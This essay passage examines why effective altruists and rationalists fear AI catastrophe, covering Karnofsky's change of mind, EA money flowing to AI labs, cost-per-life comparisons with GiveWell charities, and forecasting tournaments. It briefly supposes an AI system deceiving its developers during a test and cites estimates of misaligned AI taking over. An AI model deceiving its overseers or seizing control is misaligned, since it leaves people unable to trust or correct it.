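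He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the institute's questions or afraid of looking unserious, but didn't seem to have definite reasons to dismiss the danger. He also kept talking to the institute, and Open Philanthropy (2013) records him asking Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser who was doing what. In January 2014 his team began a brief investigation of AI risk. By June he guessed that the lack of activity came from neglect.

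Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book-length case for existential risk from AI published that summer, had the largest effect on Karnofsky. He had skimmed it before publication and thought its message very similar to the institute's, though Bostrom put it more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it got much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky found none of the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher make the argument about tools that he had made himself.

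Early in 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit that Tallinn had co-founded, brought AI researchers together for a safety conference in Puerto Rico. Reports from the conference convinced Karnofsky that the hidden counterarguments he had been expecting did not exist, though he thought the open letter that followed was worded too broadly to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. He now believed that no academic field contained the relevant experts, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the question than Bostrom and some of the staff at MIRI.

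Changes in AI technology also influenced Karnofsky. Interest was growing in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get rewards, and he came to think that this might make agents easier to build than tools. Modern neural networks were also very hard to inspect, whereas he had assumed that users would be able to see how an AI reached its answers. He also thought MIRI had become better run. He had studied the history of philanthropy and found more successes than he expected among people who reasoned their way to a bold idea without testing it step by step.

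The book contained little Karnofsky had not already heard, which I think is the most telling detail. Its reception changed what he thought other people knew. That reaction was reasonable to learn from, but it is weaker evidence of danger than it may look. Experts may have no good reply to an argument because they examined it and could not refute it, or because they gave it little thought. Karnofsky himself thought most AI researchers had not considered the matter closely, so their lack of a rebuttal was better evidence about his old assumption than about the danger.

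### The part other people played

Karnofsky expected readers to wonder whether new friends had changed his views, and wrote in Open Philanthropy's document that his changing social circle was a factor, "though a relatively minor one". He shared a house with Beckstead, who introduced him to other people's views. Beckstead had argued with him in the comments before working at Bostrom's institute and then at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky's other housemates sympathised with EA's goals but were not closely involved. He saw few other members of the movement socially, though he dealt with many at work.

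In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) writes that his views on AI, the EA community and speculative projects changed partly because of one another. As he came to think better of the community, he became more inclined to believe that its members had thought their arguments through, and he admits to something close to deference. A person cannot easily measure such influences on himself, and Karnofsky adds that he is not certain he was right to change his views.

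In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed Karnofsky's personal ties to Dario Amodei and Amodei's sister alongside a grant to OpenAI. Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both lived with Karnofsky, were then OpenAI researchers and advisers to Open Philanthropy. Critics often cite these facts against Karnofsky. The ties are a good reason to examine the grant, but evidence about 2017 cannot show what persuaded him in 2014.

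Friendship was probably not the main cause, because he would have changed his mind sooner. He had been meeting believers since 2007, enjoyed their company and writing, and went to their conference in 2011. During those years he suspected that he liked their arguments because they "speak my language", and he tried to correct for it. He changed his mind after contact with AI researchers outside the group, although he still relied on friends for much of what he knew about those researchers.

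### The first large grants and the AI companies

In 2015 Open Philanthropy, an offshoot of GiveWell, helped fund a Future of Life Institute programme of research grants. The following year it made AI risk a major priority and a larger "bet" than any of its other focus areas, though not necessarily in dollars. Karnofsky said his own change of mind about AI risk was a major factor. It could redirect so much money because Open Philanthropy deliberately let its leaders' judgement determine its grants.

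In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was building advanced AI, and Karnofsky received a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wanted influence over OpenAI because the company might become extremely important if powerful AI arrived within 20 years. In October it also awarded $3.75 million over three years to MIRI, which was trying to make advanced AI safe and which Karnofsky had once told donors not to fund, as recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. Beckstead investigated the MIRI grant, which was one-eighth the size of OpenAI's.

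People who feared AI had been helping AI companies for years by then. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, in 2010, shortly before they co-founded DeepMind. According to Salon, Hassabis then asked for money from Peter Thiel, an investor who had helped start the conference, and got $1.85 million. Tallinn invested the next year. Legg had been writing on Yudkowsky's mailing list and on LessWrong, where he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". This was before anyone used the name "effective altruism", so the early help came from the rationalists and their donors.

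According to Palladium's critique, Yudkowsky's arguments and the Puerto Rico conference inspired OpenAI's founders. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed the open letter there and co-founded the company months later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said, partly in jest, that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. EA's philanthropists became involved with the company late. The critique also describes the Future of Life Institute as funded by Open Philanthropy, but according to Karnofsky, that money came after the conference.

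They were much closer to Anthropic, which Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Tallinn put in $25 million and led the first funding round of $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who has also given heavily to EA projects, invested too. Many early employees were effective altruists.

Torres argues that without the "doomers" there would probably be no race to build advanced AI. I doubt anyone can establish this, because large technology companies had commercial reasons to pursue AI anyway. But the history does affect how to read warnings from the heads of these companies. Some of those who say that AI could kill everyone got that belief from the same small network as the rationalists, so their agreement with the rationalists is not fully independent.

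### From FTX to 2026

Worry within EA did not rise steadily after the first grants. In about 2020, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, recalled in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* how views had changed over the previous three years. Members had come to think sudden leaps in AI and its very early arrival were less likely, their concerns had become more varied, and the mood was less doom-laden. He did not think new evidence could explain all of this. His impression comes from the people he knew, but it counts against the idea that members of a close community can only make one another more afraid.

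FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. Palladium reports that FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, was EA's second-largest donor until police arrested him for fraud, and that FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic. EA lost his support and much of its reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, and the subject EA had been warning about became front-page news. Because the two events happened so close together, dates alone can't separate the collapse's effect on EA's later priorities from ChatGPT's.

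The leading organisations then moved further towards AI. In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the transition to human-level AI go well. Longterm Wiki reports that Karnofsky joined Anthropic the same year. Robinson's remarks to AFP suggest that the shift was clearer in the organisations' emphasis than in their funding. AI systems were also improving quickly at the time, so outside events may explain the shift as much as the movement's own habits do.

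### What the order of events supports

The two movements did not reach the worry independently. Bostrom and Yudkowsky came out of the same transhumanist discussions, and their readers brought the argument to GiveWell before effective altruism had a name. By the time it had one, the two groups shared many members. Their agreement should therefore count as closer to one opinion than two.

Contact with believers was not enough to spread the worry, though. Karnofsky was in contact with them for years before he changed his mind, and global health and poverty was still clearly the top cause among effective altruists in 2015, eight years after GiveWell's founders first heard about the danger. Karnofsky was persuaded after he looked for good counterarguments and failed to find them, but he was unusual in having the time to look and a staff to help. Most members had neither, and once Open Philanthropy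 had made AI a priority, they could also follow his example. We cannot tell from this history how many of them weighed the argument for themselves.

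## Do shared moral views explain it?

Moral views can explain why someone makes AI catastrophe a priority, but not why they think it is likely. A person who cares deeply about future generations but thinks AI is harmless has no reason to work on AI safety. Conversely, a quarter of the voters in Jain's poll thought extinction from AI was likely but did not treat it as a top issue.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

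Effective altruists compare causes by asking three things about each. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem extra resources would solve, and neglectedness is how few resources it already gets. With suitable definitions, the three multiply to give the good that an extra dollar does:

good per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

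The last term measures neglectedness. If 2,000 people work on one problem and 200,000 on another, adding ten people to each increases the first workforce by 0.5% and the second by 0.005%. If the problems are equal in scale and tractability, those ten people do 100 times as much good on the more neglected one. AI alignment scores well on neglectedness because so few people work on it.

The scale term depends on whose lives a donor counts, which is a moral question, but also on how likely the donor thinks catastrophe is. Suppose two donors share the moral view that only people now alive count. If one puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% and the other at 0.1%, their estimates of scale will differ a hundredfold.

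The test does depend on one moral assumption. Effective altruists, like Peter Singer, believe that a life matters equally whoever and wherever the person is. This belief may help explain why they act on large, remote problems that other people leave alone. It cannot explain why some of them choose AI, because those who pay for bednets share it.

### Astronomical waste

Concern for future people could favour work on AI risk over bednets. The best-known argument for this is in Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom assumes that our galactic supercluster has about 10¹³ stars, each with room for ten billion people around it. On those figures, each second of delay in settling the supercluster means the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

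Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although delaying technology also wastes resources. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny share of what is available, whereas extinction wastes all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so Bostrom considers a cut of one percentage point in existential risk worth more than 10 million years of delay. He thinks this should persuade utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible, and most other people who add up welfare without heavily discounting the future.

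Bostrom's argument works however small the risk is, as long as people can reduce it. He did not argue in the paper that extinction was likely or that AI would cause it, so a reader could accept the argument and still have a very low p(doom).

Many people reject Bostrom's premise that it is a loss if happy people never come into existence. On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because of what it does to those who exist or will exist anyway. Bostrom estimated that extinction would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, which put it in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. He wrote that for someone with this view, preventing extinction is "very important but not completely dominating".

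Bostrom added that people alive today might survive long enough to benefit from advanced technology, for instance if it halted ageing, which would give a person-affecting altruist a reason to hurry. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. If safe AI would have saved them all, a year's delay is worth accepting on this view only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points. By Bostrom's calculation, a utilitarian should accept the same delay to lower the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. Two people with the same p(doom) can therefore disagree, for purely moral reasons, about whether to pause AI.

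### A billion dollars, counting only people alive today

Donors can sometimes justify spending on AI safety without counting future generations. Suppose $1 billion of this spending would cut the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. With eight billion people alive today, that would save an expected 800,000 lives, at $1,250 each.

For grants made from 2022 to 2024, GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the average cost of saving a life at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives to vaccinate infants and $5,500 for mosquito nets. On the assumed figures, AI safety is about three to four times as cost-effective as these programmes.

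AI safety loses this advantage if it lowers the risk by much less than assumed. Malaria medicine saves a life for $3,500, so $1 billion saves about 286,000 people. To match that, the same money spent on AI safety must lower the risk by 0.0036 percentage points. To match mosquito nets, it must lower the risk by 0.0023 points. If the true effect is a tenth of the assumed 0.01 points, AI safety costs $12,500 per life saved, and the donor should buy malaria medicine instead.

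Two adjustments to this comparison partly cancel out. GiveWell's programmes mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person, so comparing years of life would favour the charities somewhat more. But the charities could not absorb another billion dollars at the same cost per life. GiveWell directed about $1.45 billion to its current top charities over the 16 years to 2024, and it expects its cost per life to rise if its funding grows quickly, because it funds the best opportunities first.

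The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2022) used a similar calculation in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"* to argue that effective altruists need not mention longtermism when they talk about AI. He points out that AI might kill "you and everyone you know", which is alarming enough without considering descendants in the year 30,000. He values a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse at 7,000 lives, which GiveWell's charities could save for about $30 million. At that rate, $1 billion spent on preventing the apocalypse would match those charities if it cut the risk by 0.0033 percentage points, which agrees with the thresholds above.

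Alexander had to invent a case in which caring about the far future changes what a donor should do. In it, the donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and preventing the war is better only if future generations count. He doubted that such choices often come up.

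William MacAskill, who wrote a book in favour of longtermism, replied under Alexander's post that this agreement was fragile and could end as more money went into reducing existential risk. In the example, this could happen once the next $1 billion reduced the risk by less than 0.0023 points. A donor who counts only people now alive should then go back to funding malaria work, while a longtermist should keep paying for AI safety. MacAskill also feared that people recruited without appeals to longtermism might decide that AI's benefits to themselves outweighed a small risk, and want to speed up its development.

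Governments have a lower standard of cost-effectiveness to meet than GiveWell's donors. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a $400 billion American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They assume that over ten years it would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, and discount the total because the benefit comes later. The discounted benefit is $646 billion, well above the cost, and about 80% of it would go to Americans already alive.

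But if lives in every country count equally, as they do for effective altruists, the programme would save an expected five million lives, at $80,000 each. Even if it cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, each life would cost $16,000 to save, nearly three times as much as with mosquito nets. At most $10 billion of the programme's budget is for AI. To match malaria medicine at $4,000 a life, that money alone would have to cut the risk by 0.05 percentage points.

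All of these comparisons depend on an effect that nobody has measured. GiveWell can draw on trials of nets and medicine, but still warns that its cost-effectiveness estimates "should not be taken literally". Shulman and Thornley defend their 0.1 points by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours and judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this "a low bar", which may be right, but it is a judgement. Alexander admits that for one-in-a-million effects, "we can't reliably calculate numbers that low".

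Whether people accept the present-day case therefore depends mainly on what they think AI safety work can achieve. With eight billion lives at stake, someone who believes that a few good research programmes could cut the risk by a whole percentage point does not need longtermism to support the work, but the number of lives is no reason to support it for someone who thinks it is useless.

### How much does the far future add?

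If a reduction in existential risk is too small to justify the spending for people alive today, whether the spending is worthwhile depends on the number of future people. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, grants longtermists their moral view that more happy lives are better, but argues that their calculations overstate the value of reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude.

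One calculation he criticizes is from a paper Bostrom published in 2013. Bostrom supposed that Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

Thorstad objects that humanity faces risks in every century. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving ten million centuries, people would have to keep the risk below about two in a million per century, while many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. A seemingly tiny cut in risk over the whole future may therefore require enormous cuts in each century. People today can make their own century safer but have little control over dangers a million centuries away.

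Those later dangers also reduce the value of surviving this one. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving one century, 64% of surviving two and 51% of surviving three. Adding these chances over all future centuries gives an expected future of four centuries (0.8 ÷ 0.2). With ten billion lives per century, that is 40 billion lives. MacAskill gets 5 × 10¹⁶ lives by assuming that ten billion people at a time live on Earth for another 500 million years.

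Counterintuitively, people who expect all later centuries to be very dangerous should therefore place less value on getting through this one, which gives them less reason to work on existential risk.

Thorstad also doubts that the population will stay large. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children each, down from more than five in 1965, and in many rich countries the average is far below two. He cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only about 30 billion more people will ever be born if such trends continue.

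The table applies these estimates to the $1 billion example. The last column shows how much AI safety work would have to reduce the risk to match GiveWell's cheapest programme, which costs $3,500 per life saved.

| Whose lives count | Lives at stake | Cost per life if the cut is 0.01 points | Cut needed to match $3,500 a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | $1,250 | 0.0036 points |
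| Also 30 billion people yet to be born | 38 billion | $263 | 0.00075 points |
| Also 40 billion, if risk stays at 20% a century | 48 billion | $208 | 0.0006 points |
| Bostrom's billion years on Earth | 10¹⁶ | a tenth of a cent | 0.000000003 points |

Counting future people, rather than only those alive today, makes the spending about five or six times as valuable with Thorstad's numbers and more than a million times as valuable with Bostrom's. A donor who accepts Thorstad's smaller estimate of the future population still has to ask whether AI safety work is anywhere near as effective as assumed.

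Thorstad's own example shows how much depends on that effect. He recalculated the value of a $250 billion biosecurity programme. One published model had put its cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Assuming a 20% risk per century and a programme that lowers only this century's risk, he found that the cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. He takes about $100 as the standard set by global health charities. But in that model the full $250 billion lowers the risk by at most 0.00014 percentage points, while the AI example assumes at least 70 times that reduction for $1 billion.

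Toby Ord, who co-founded Giving What We Can, replied to *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* on the EA Forum. He agreed that a persistently high risk would reduce the value of preventing catastrophe now from "overwhelming" to "just 'large'", and said his own book made the same point. But he thought Bostrom's argument needed only a small chance, say one in a million, that the risk would eventually fall very low and stay there, whether or not the intervention caused the fall. He thinks such low risks are possible because nautiluses, a family of shelled sea creatures, have lasted about 500 million years.

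Ord also thought that adding cases of permanent population decline would barely change the average, because the rare, enormous futures dominate it. One reader asked why he considered it more contentious to assume that risk stays high than that it falls, and called this the heart of the disagreement. One possible answer comes from Alexander, who says most longtermists he meets expect that within a century AI will either end civilisation or solve, or at least transform, its other problems. If they are right, surviving AI could make later centuries much safer. That is a prediction about technology, so even the astronomical version of the argument depends partly on a factual belief that outsiders may not hold.

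### Tiny probabilities

Ord suggested that a better criticism would accept the averages and question whether people should choose by them when so much of the value comes from very unlikely outcomes. This is the problem in Pascal's mugging, the thought experiment that Karnofsky used against the Singularity Institute. Suppose a stranger promises to save 1,000 lives if you give him your wallet, and you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he will. The expected benefit is a millionth of a life, so you refuse. He then promises to save 10¹⁵ lives. Even if you now put the chance at one in a trillion, the expected benefit is 1,000 lives. Unless your estimate of the chance falls as fast as his promises grow, he can always name a number large enough to make you hand over the wallet.

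The case for people alive today does not have this problem. To compete with GiveWell's charities, $1 billion needs between a 1 in 44,000 and a 1 in 28,000 chance of preventing extinction. People often act on similar odds. Shulman and Thornley report that economists often value safety measures by finding out what people will pay to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000. One donor giving $4,000, like the single voter in Beckstead's example, has a far smaller chance of making the difference, but many donors together can have a substantial one.

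If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, spending $1 billion would be worthwhile even for a three-in-100-billion chance of saving them. No evidence about AI research could distinguish that chance from zero, so the comparison with Pascal's mugger is fair in this case.

A future that large can also seem to justify terrible acts. *More Longtermism* (Ball 2022) quotes an objection from the journalist Matt Yglesias, who imagines that killing half of humanity would cut the risk of extinction from climate change from 0.001% to 0.0001%. Among people now alive, that saves 72,000 in expectation and kills four billion. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, it saves 90 billion, far more than it kills. Longtermists can reply that some acts are wrong however many lives they save, or that the future holds far fewer people. With Thorstad's figure of 38 billion lives, the killing saves only about 340,000. Shulman and Thornley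 accept a milder form of the objection. They think the longtermist argument would lead governments to impose extreme costs on living people for tiny cuts in risk, which voters would reject, and they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead.

### What effective altruists say they believe

The 2022 EA Survey measured how many effective altruists hold several moral views that critics attribute to them. Only 46% of respondents agreed that our effect on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, and 37% disagreed. More respondents, 66%, were comfortable supporting work with a low probability of a high impact. But only 37% endorsed being roughly risk-neutral, while 41% rejected it. Being risk-neutral means judging a gamble by its average result, even if that makes them more likely to achieve nothing. Just 27% agreed that most of the future's expected value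 lies in the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings.

The longtermist statement was strong, and someone who holds the milder longtermist view that the far future is one key concern among others might well have disagreed with it. About 64% of respondents gave their highest rating to a cause that the organisers classed as longtermist, such as AI risk or biosecurity. At least one in six respondents must have done so without endorsing the statement.

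People who agreed with one of these four ideas tended to agree with the others. The average of a respondent's four answers correlated at .55 with how strongly they preferred longtermist causes to near-term ones, so it accounts for about 30% of the variation in that preference (.55 squared). That is a large share for four survey questions, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

This result reflects more than longtermism. Only the statement about the long-term future is plainly about whose interests matter. Two of the others are about taking risks, and the one about digital minds is partly a forecast. Agreement with the four ideas was also linked much more weakly to support for preventing nuclear war and engineered pandemics than to support for work on AI risk. If concern for future generations were the main influence, people who agreed with these ideas should have rated all three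 causes highly, so something more specific than wanting humanity to survive sets supporters of AI work apart from other effective altruists.

In the 2024 survey, the same four ideas were more closely associated with high ratings for AI risk than for other existential risks, and the organisers called the link between the longtermist statement and AI risk strong. Respondents who rated AI risk more highly also allocated much more of the movement's resources to longtermist causes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the organisers' label for that category included global catastrophic risks, so someone who expected AI to kill them within ten years would have had to put resources there too.

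A correlation also cannot show which view came first. Longtermism may lead people to fear AI, or people who already fear AI may adopt longtermism because it supports their choice of cause. People could also pick up both views from the community, since highly engaged respondents in 2022 were more likely to agree with all four ideas. The timing suggests longtermism did not cause the recent growth in concern. Between 2022 and 2024, average agreement with the longtermist statement fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, while ratings for AI risk rose.

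Respondents who gave AI risk a high priority in 2024 also tended to reject the idea that the movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics. In 2022, 23% of all respondents favoured such deference and 46% opposed it. Willingness to overrule experts reflects a view about whom to believe, so differences over whose lives count do not explain it. It could affect both how likely people think an AI catastrophe is and how much they want to do about it.

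## Does putting numbers on beliefs explain it?

Superforecasters put numbers on their beliefs at least as diligently as effective altruists and rationalists do. Yet in the largest forecasting tournament on existential risk, the typical superforecaster gave AI less than a 1 in 200 chance of causing human extinction by 2100. So putting numbers on beliefs cannot be what makes someone's p(doom) high, though it may make them take a low p(doom) more seriously.

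### Bets, scores and calibration

Rationalists like credences because other people can test them, for example with bets. Suppose Anna is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it won't. To her, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 60 cents, and so is a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. If she buys both at that price, she spends $1.20 and collects $1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Cooking the Dutch Books*, by the blogger fabricatidiem, explains why people whose credences break the laws of probability are vulnerable to one.

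This test only rules out inconsistent beliefs. A bookmaker can't guarantee a profit from someone who gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance and its absence 99%, or from someone who says 20% and 80%.

The other test compares forecasts with events. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% for rain scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. After a few hundred forecasts, people can see whether they are well calibrated. The LessWrong post *King David's ‰* mentions that Scott Alexander checks his calibration every year.

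Superforecasters earn the name through scores of this kind. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), they make up about 1.5% of a pool of volunteer forecasters, and the questions they answer are much tidier than most real problems.

A p(doom) gets hardly any of this feedback. Nobody could collect on a bet that AI will kill everyone, and survival would be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. If one forecaster says 3% and another says 0.38%, they give survival a 97% and a 99.62% chance, so living to 2100 would favour the second by a factor of only 1.03. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives slow feedback as one reason why ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly.

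### How a number could create worry

Someone who has to name a probability of AI catastrophe will find 0% hard to defend, because under Bayes' rule no evidence could raise it. If they settle on 0.38%, multiplying by eight billion people gives about 30 million expected deaths, more than the population of Australia.

How people ask for the number can also inflate it. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) pointed to a survey of the public in which respondents' median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is equivalent to about 530 expected deaths.

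One reader's explanation was that people usually see percentages used for things like elections, where the chances run from about 5% to 95%, and odds used for lotteries. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected by the format. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could change a p(doom) tenfold. Effective altruists and rationalists nearly always state their p(doom) as a percentage, which may push their estimates up.

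Averaging over several theories has a similar effect. Suppose a woman is 90% confident in a theory on which the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, and gives 10% to a theory on which it is 30%. Her overall probability of catastrophe is 3.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the theory she thinks is probably wrong. The average is the right figure for calculating expected value, but someone who hears "3.1%" may take it for the risk under the theory she thinks is most likely.

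Bates makes this complaint about averages in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, his entry in a contest on AI run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by FTX. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, and he thought it more likely than not that the true risk was below 3%. He used as many explicit probabilities as anyone in the movement and got a low answer.

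### Two people, one piece of evidence

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A person starts with prior odds, meaning how probable they think a claim is compared with its negation before they see the evidence. They multiply these by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an AI system deceives its developers during a test. A sceptic who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1% and a worried person who puts it at 20% agree that such deception is three times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Each then multiplies their odds by this likelihood ratio of 3. The sceptic's odds rise from 1:99 to 3:99, or about 3%, and the worried person's rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43%.

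Neither person has made a mistake, yet the gap between their estimates has grown from 19 percentage points to 40. The sceptic would need four independent pieces of evidence this strong to reach 45%, by which time the worried person would be at 95%. Enough evidence would bring their estimates close together, but evidence about an unprecedented event is limited.

In practice they would probably also disagree about the likelihood ratio. If the sceptic thinks the developers set up the test to provoke deception, and would have seen it in a safe world too, the sceptic will put the ratio close to 1 and conclude that the result should hardly change anyone's mind.

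Bayes' rule does not determine which prior to start with. Someone who compares AI with earlier technologies that changed less than their promoters predicted may start with a low probability of catastrophe, while someone who compares it with the arrival of a more intelligent species may start with a high one. If effective altruists and rationalists tend to start with a high probability, something other than the rule must explain why.

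### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 59 questions, first alone, then in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams in which they tried to persuade one another. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to estimate the danger of biological catastrophe.

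The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for the long-range questions they paid participants for correctly predicting the other participants' answers and gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

The figures are median estimates for 2100. "Extinction" meant that the world's population fell below 5,000, and "catastrophe" that more than 10% of people died within five years. In the last two rows, the experts specialize in the danger named.

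| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates was almost as large for extinction from nuclear war, and nuclear experts didn't need rationalists to persuade them that their subject was dangerous. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the disagreement about AI therefore seems to be about how fragile civilisation is, which people may have formed a view on before they thought about AI.

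The superforecasters took the problem seriously despite their low estimates. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that when participants divided extra resources among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share of an additional $10,000 and of the time of 100 new researchers. Superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI only when they divided an imaginary $50 billion from scratch, and only in the survey after the tournament.

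The forecasters were choosing among existential risks, so their answers do not show that they would take money from malaria. But some of them could justify doing so. To match malaria medicine, $1 billion of AI safety work must cut the risk by 0.0036 percentage points. That is about 1% of the 0.38% risk the superforecasters saw and about 0.1% of the risk the AI experts saw. A superforecaster who believes good research could achieve that cut has a reason to fund it. This is the best evidence that putting numbers on beliefs matters, because most people would treat a 0.38% risk as nothing.

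### Four months of argument

Neither side persuaded the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They think participants more likely looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions that would not be settled in time to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried the others were, as AE Studio's respondents did. A later Forecasting Research Institute study that paired sceptics with worried forecasters also produced little agreement.

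Some participants blame the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought having 59 questions led to too little discussion of each one. Many superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He also didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met. Other participants complained of careless answers. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

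Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes how Alexander, a committed user of probabilities, responded to the tournament's results. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He admitted that the tournament removed his usual excuses for disagreeing with experts, since it combined specialists with people who had proved their skill at forecasting. But McCluskey's description of the superforecasters' arguments left him unimpressed, and he lowered his estimate only to 20–25%, which he said was as low as the "mysterious-number-generating lobe of my brain" would go. By that account, his number was a hunch and did not come from Bayes' rule, though the rule may guide how he revises it.

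### The experts' ties to effective altruism

About 42% of the experts said they had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers had looked for experts in academic departments, research labs and organisations working on existential risk, and they posted a call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, on the EA Forum.

This makes the experts' 3% a poor measure of what people outside the movement think. Suppose the 42% also holds for the AI experts, and every expert with EA ties gave a higher estimate than every expert without them. Then about 86% of the experts without ties would have given estimates at or below the group's median. The real split is unlikely to be so neat, but ties on this scale could raise the median considerably.

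People who study existential risk for a living may also give higher estimates because they know more. They may have connections to EA because its events are among the few places where they can meet others in their field. The tournament compared two groups that differed in expertise, forecasting skill and connections to EA, so its results can't show which difference explains the gap in their estimates.

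### Samotsvety's higher estimates

Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with very strong records in public forecasting competitions. In September 2022, while the tournament was still running, the team published an estimate that misaligned AI had a 25% chance of taking over by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2022). The estimate combined the answers of 11 members, after leaving out the highest and lowest. Individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

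A takeover could happen without killing anyone, so it should be more probable than extinction. But even the lowest of the 11 answers was higher than the 2.13% chance the tournament's superforecasters gave to an AI catastrophe, defined as the death of a tenth of humanity.

The team added some members through social connections, which the organisers say made it more EA-skewed. They therefore calculated a separate figure of 14% for the five members who had not been highly engaged in EA before joining. Here too, EA ties go with a higher estimate, but this figure comes from only five people, several of whom had become more involved in EA since joining. More importantly, 14% is still far above the superforecasters' estimates for anything similar.

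Most of the team had at least read a long report on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which they discussed section by section over several weekly meetings. Studying the argument carefully may raise people's estimates, or people willing to spend weeks on such a report may already find the subject plausible. Either way, two groups with excellent forecasting records and the same methods reached very different estimates, so skill with probabilities does not determine how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is.

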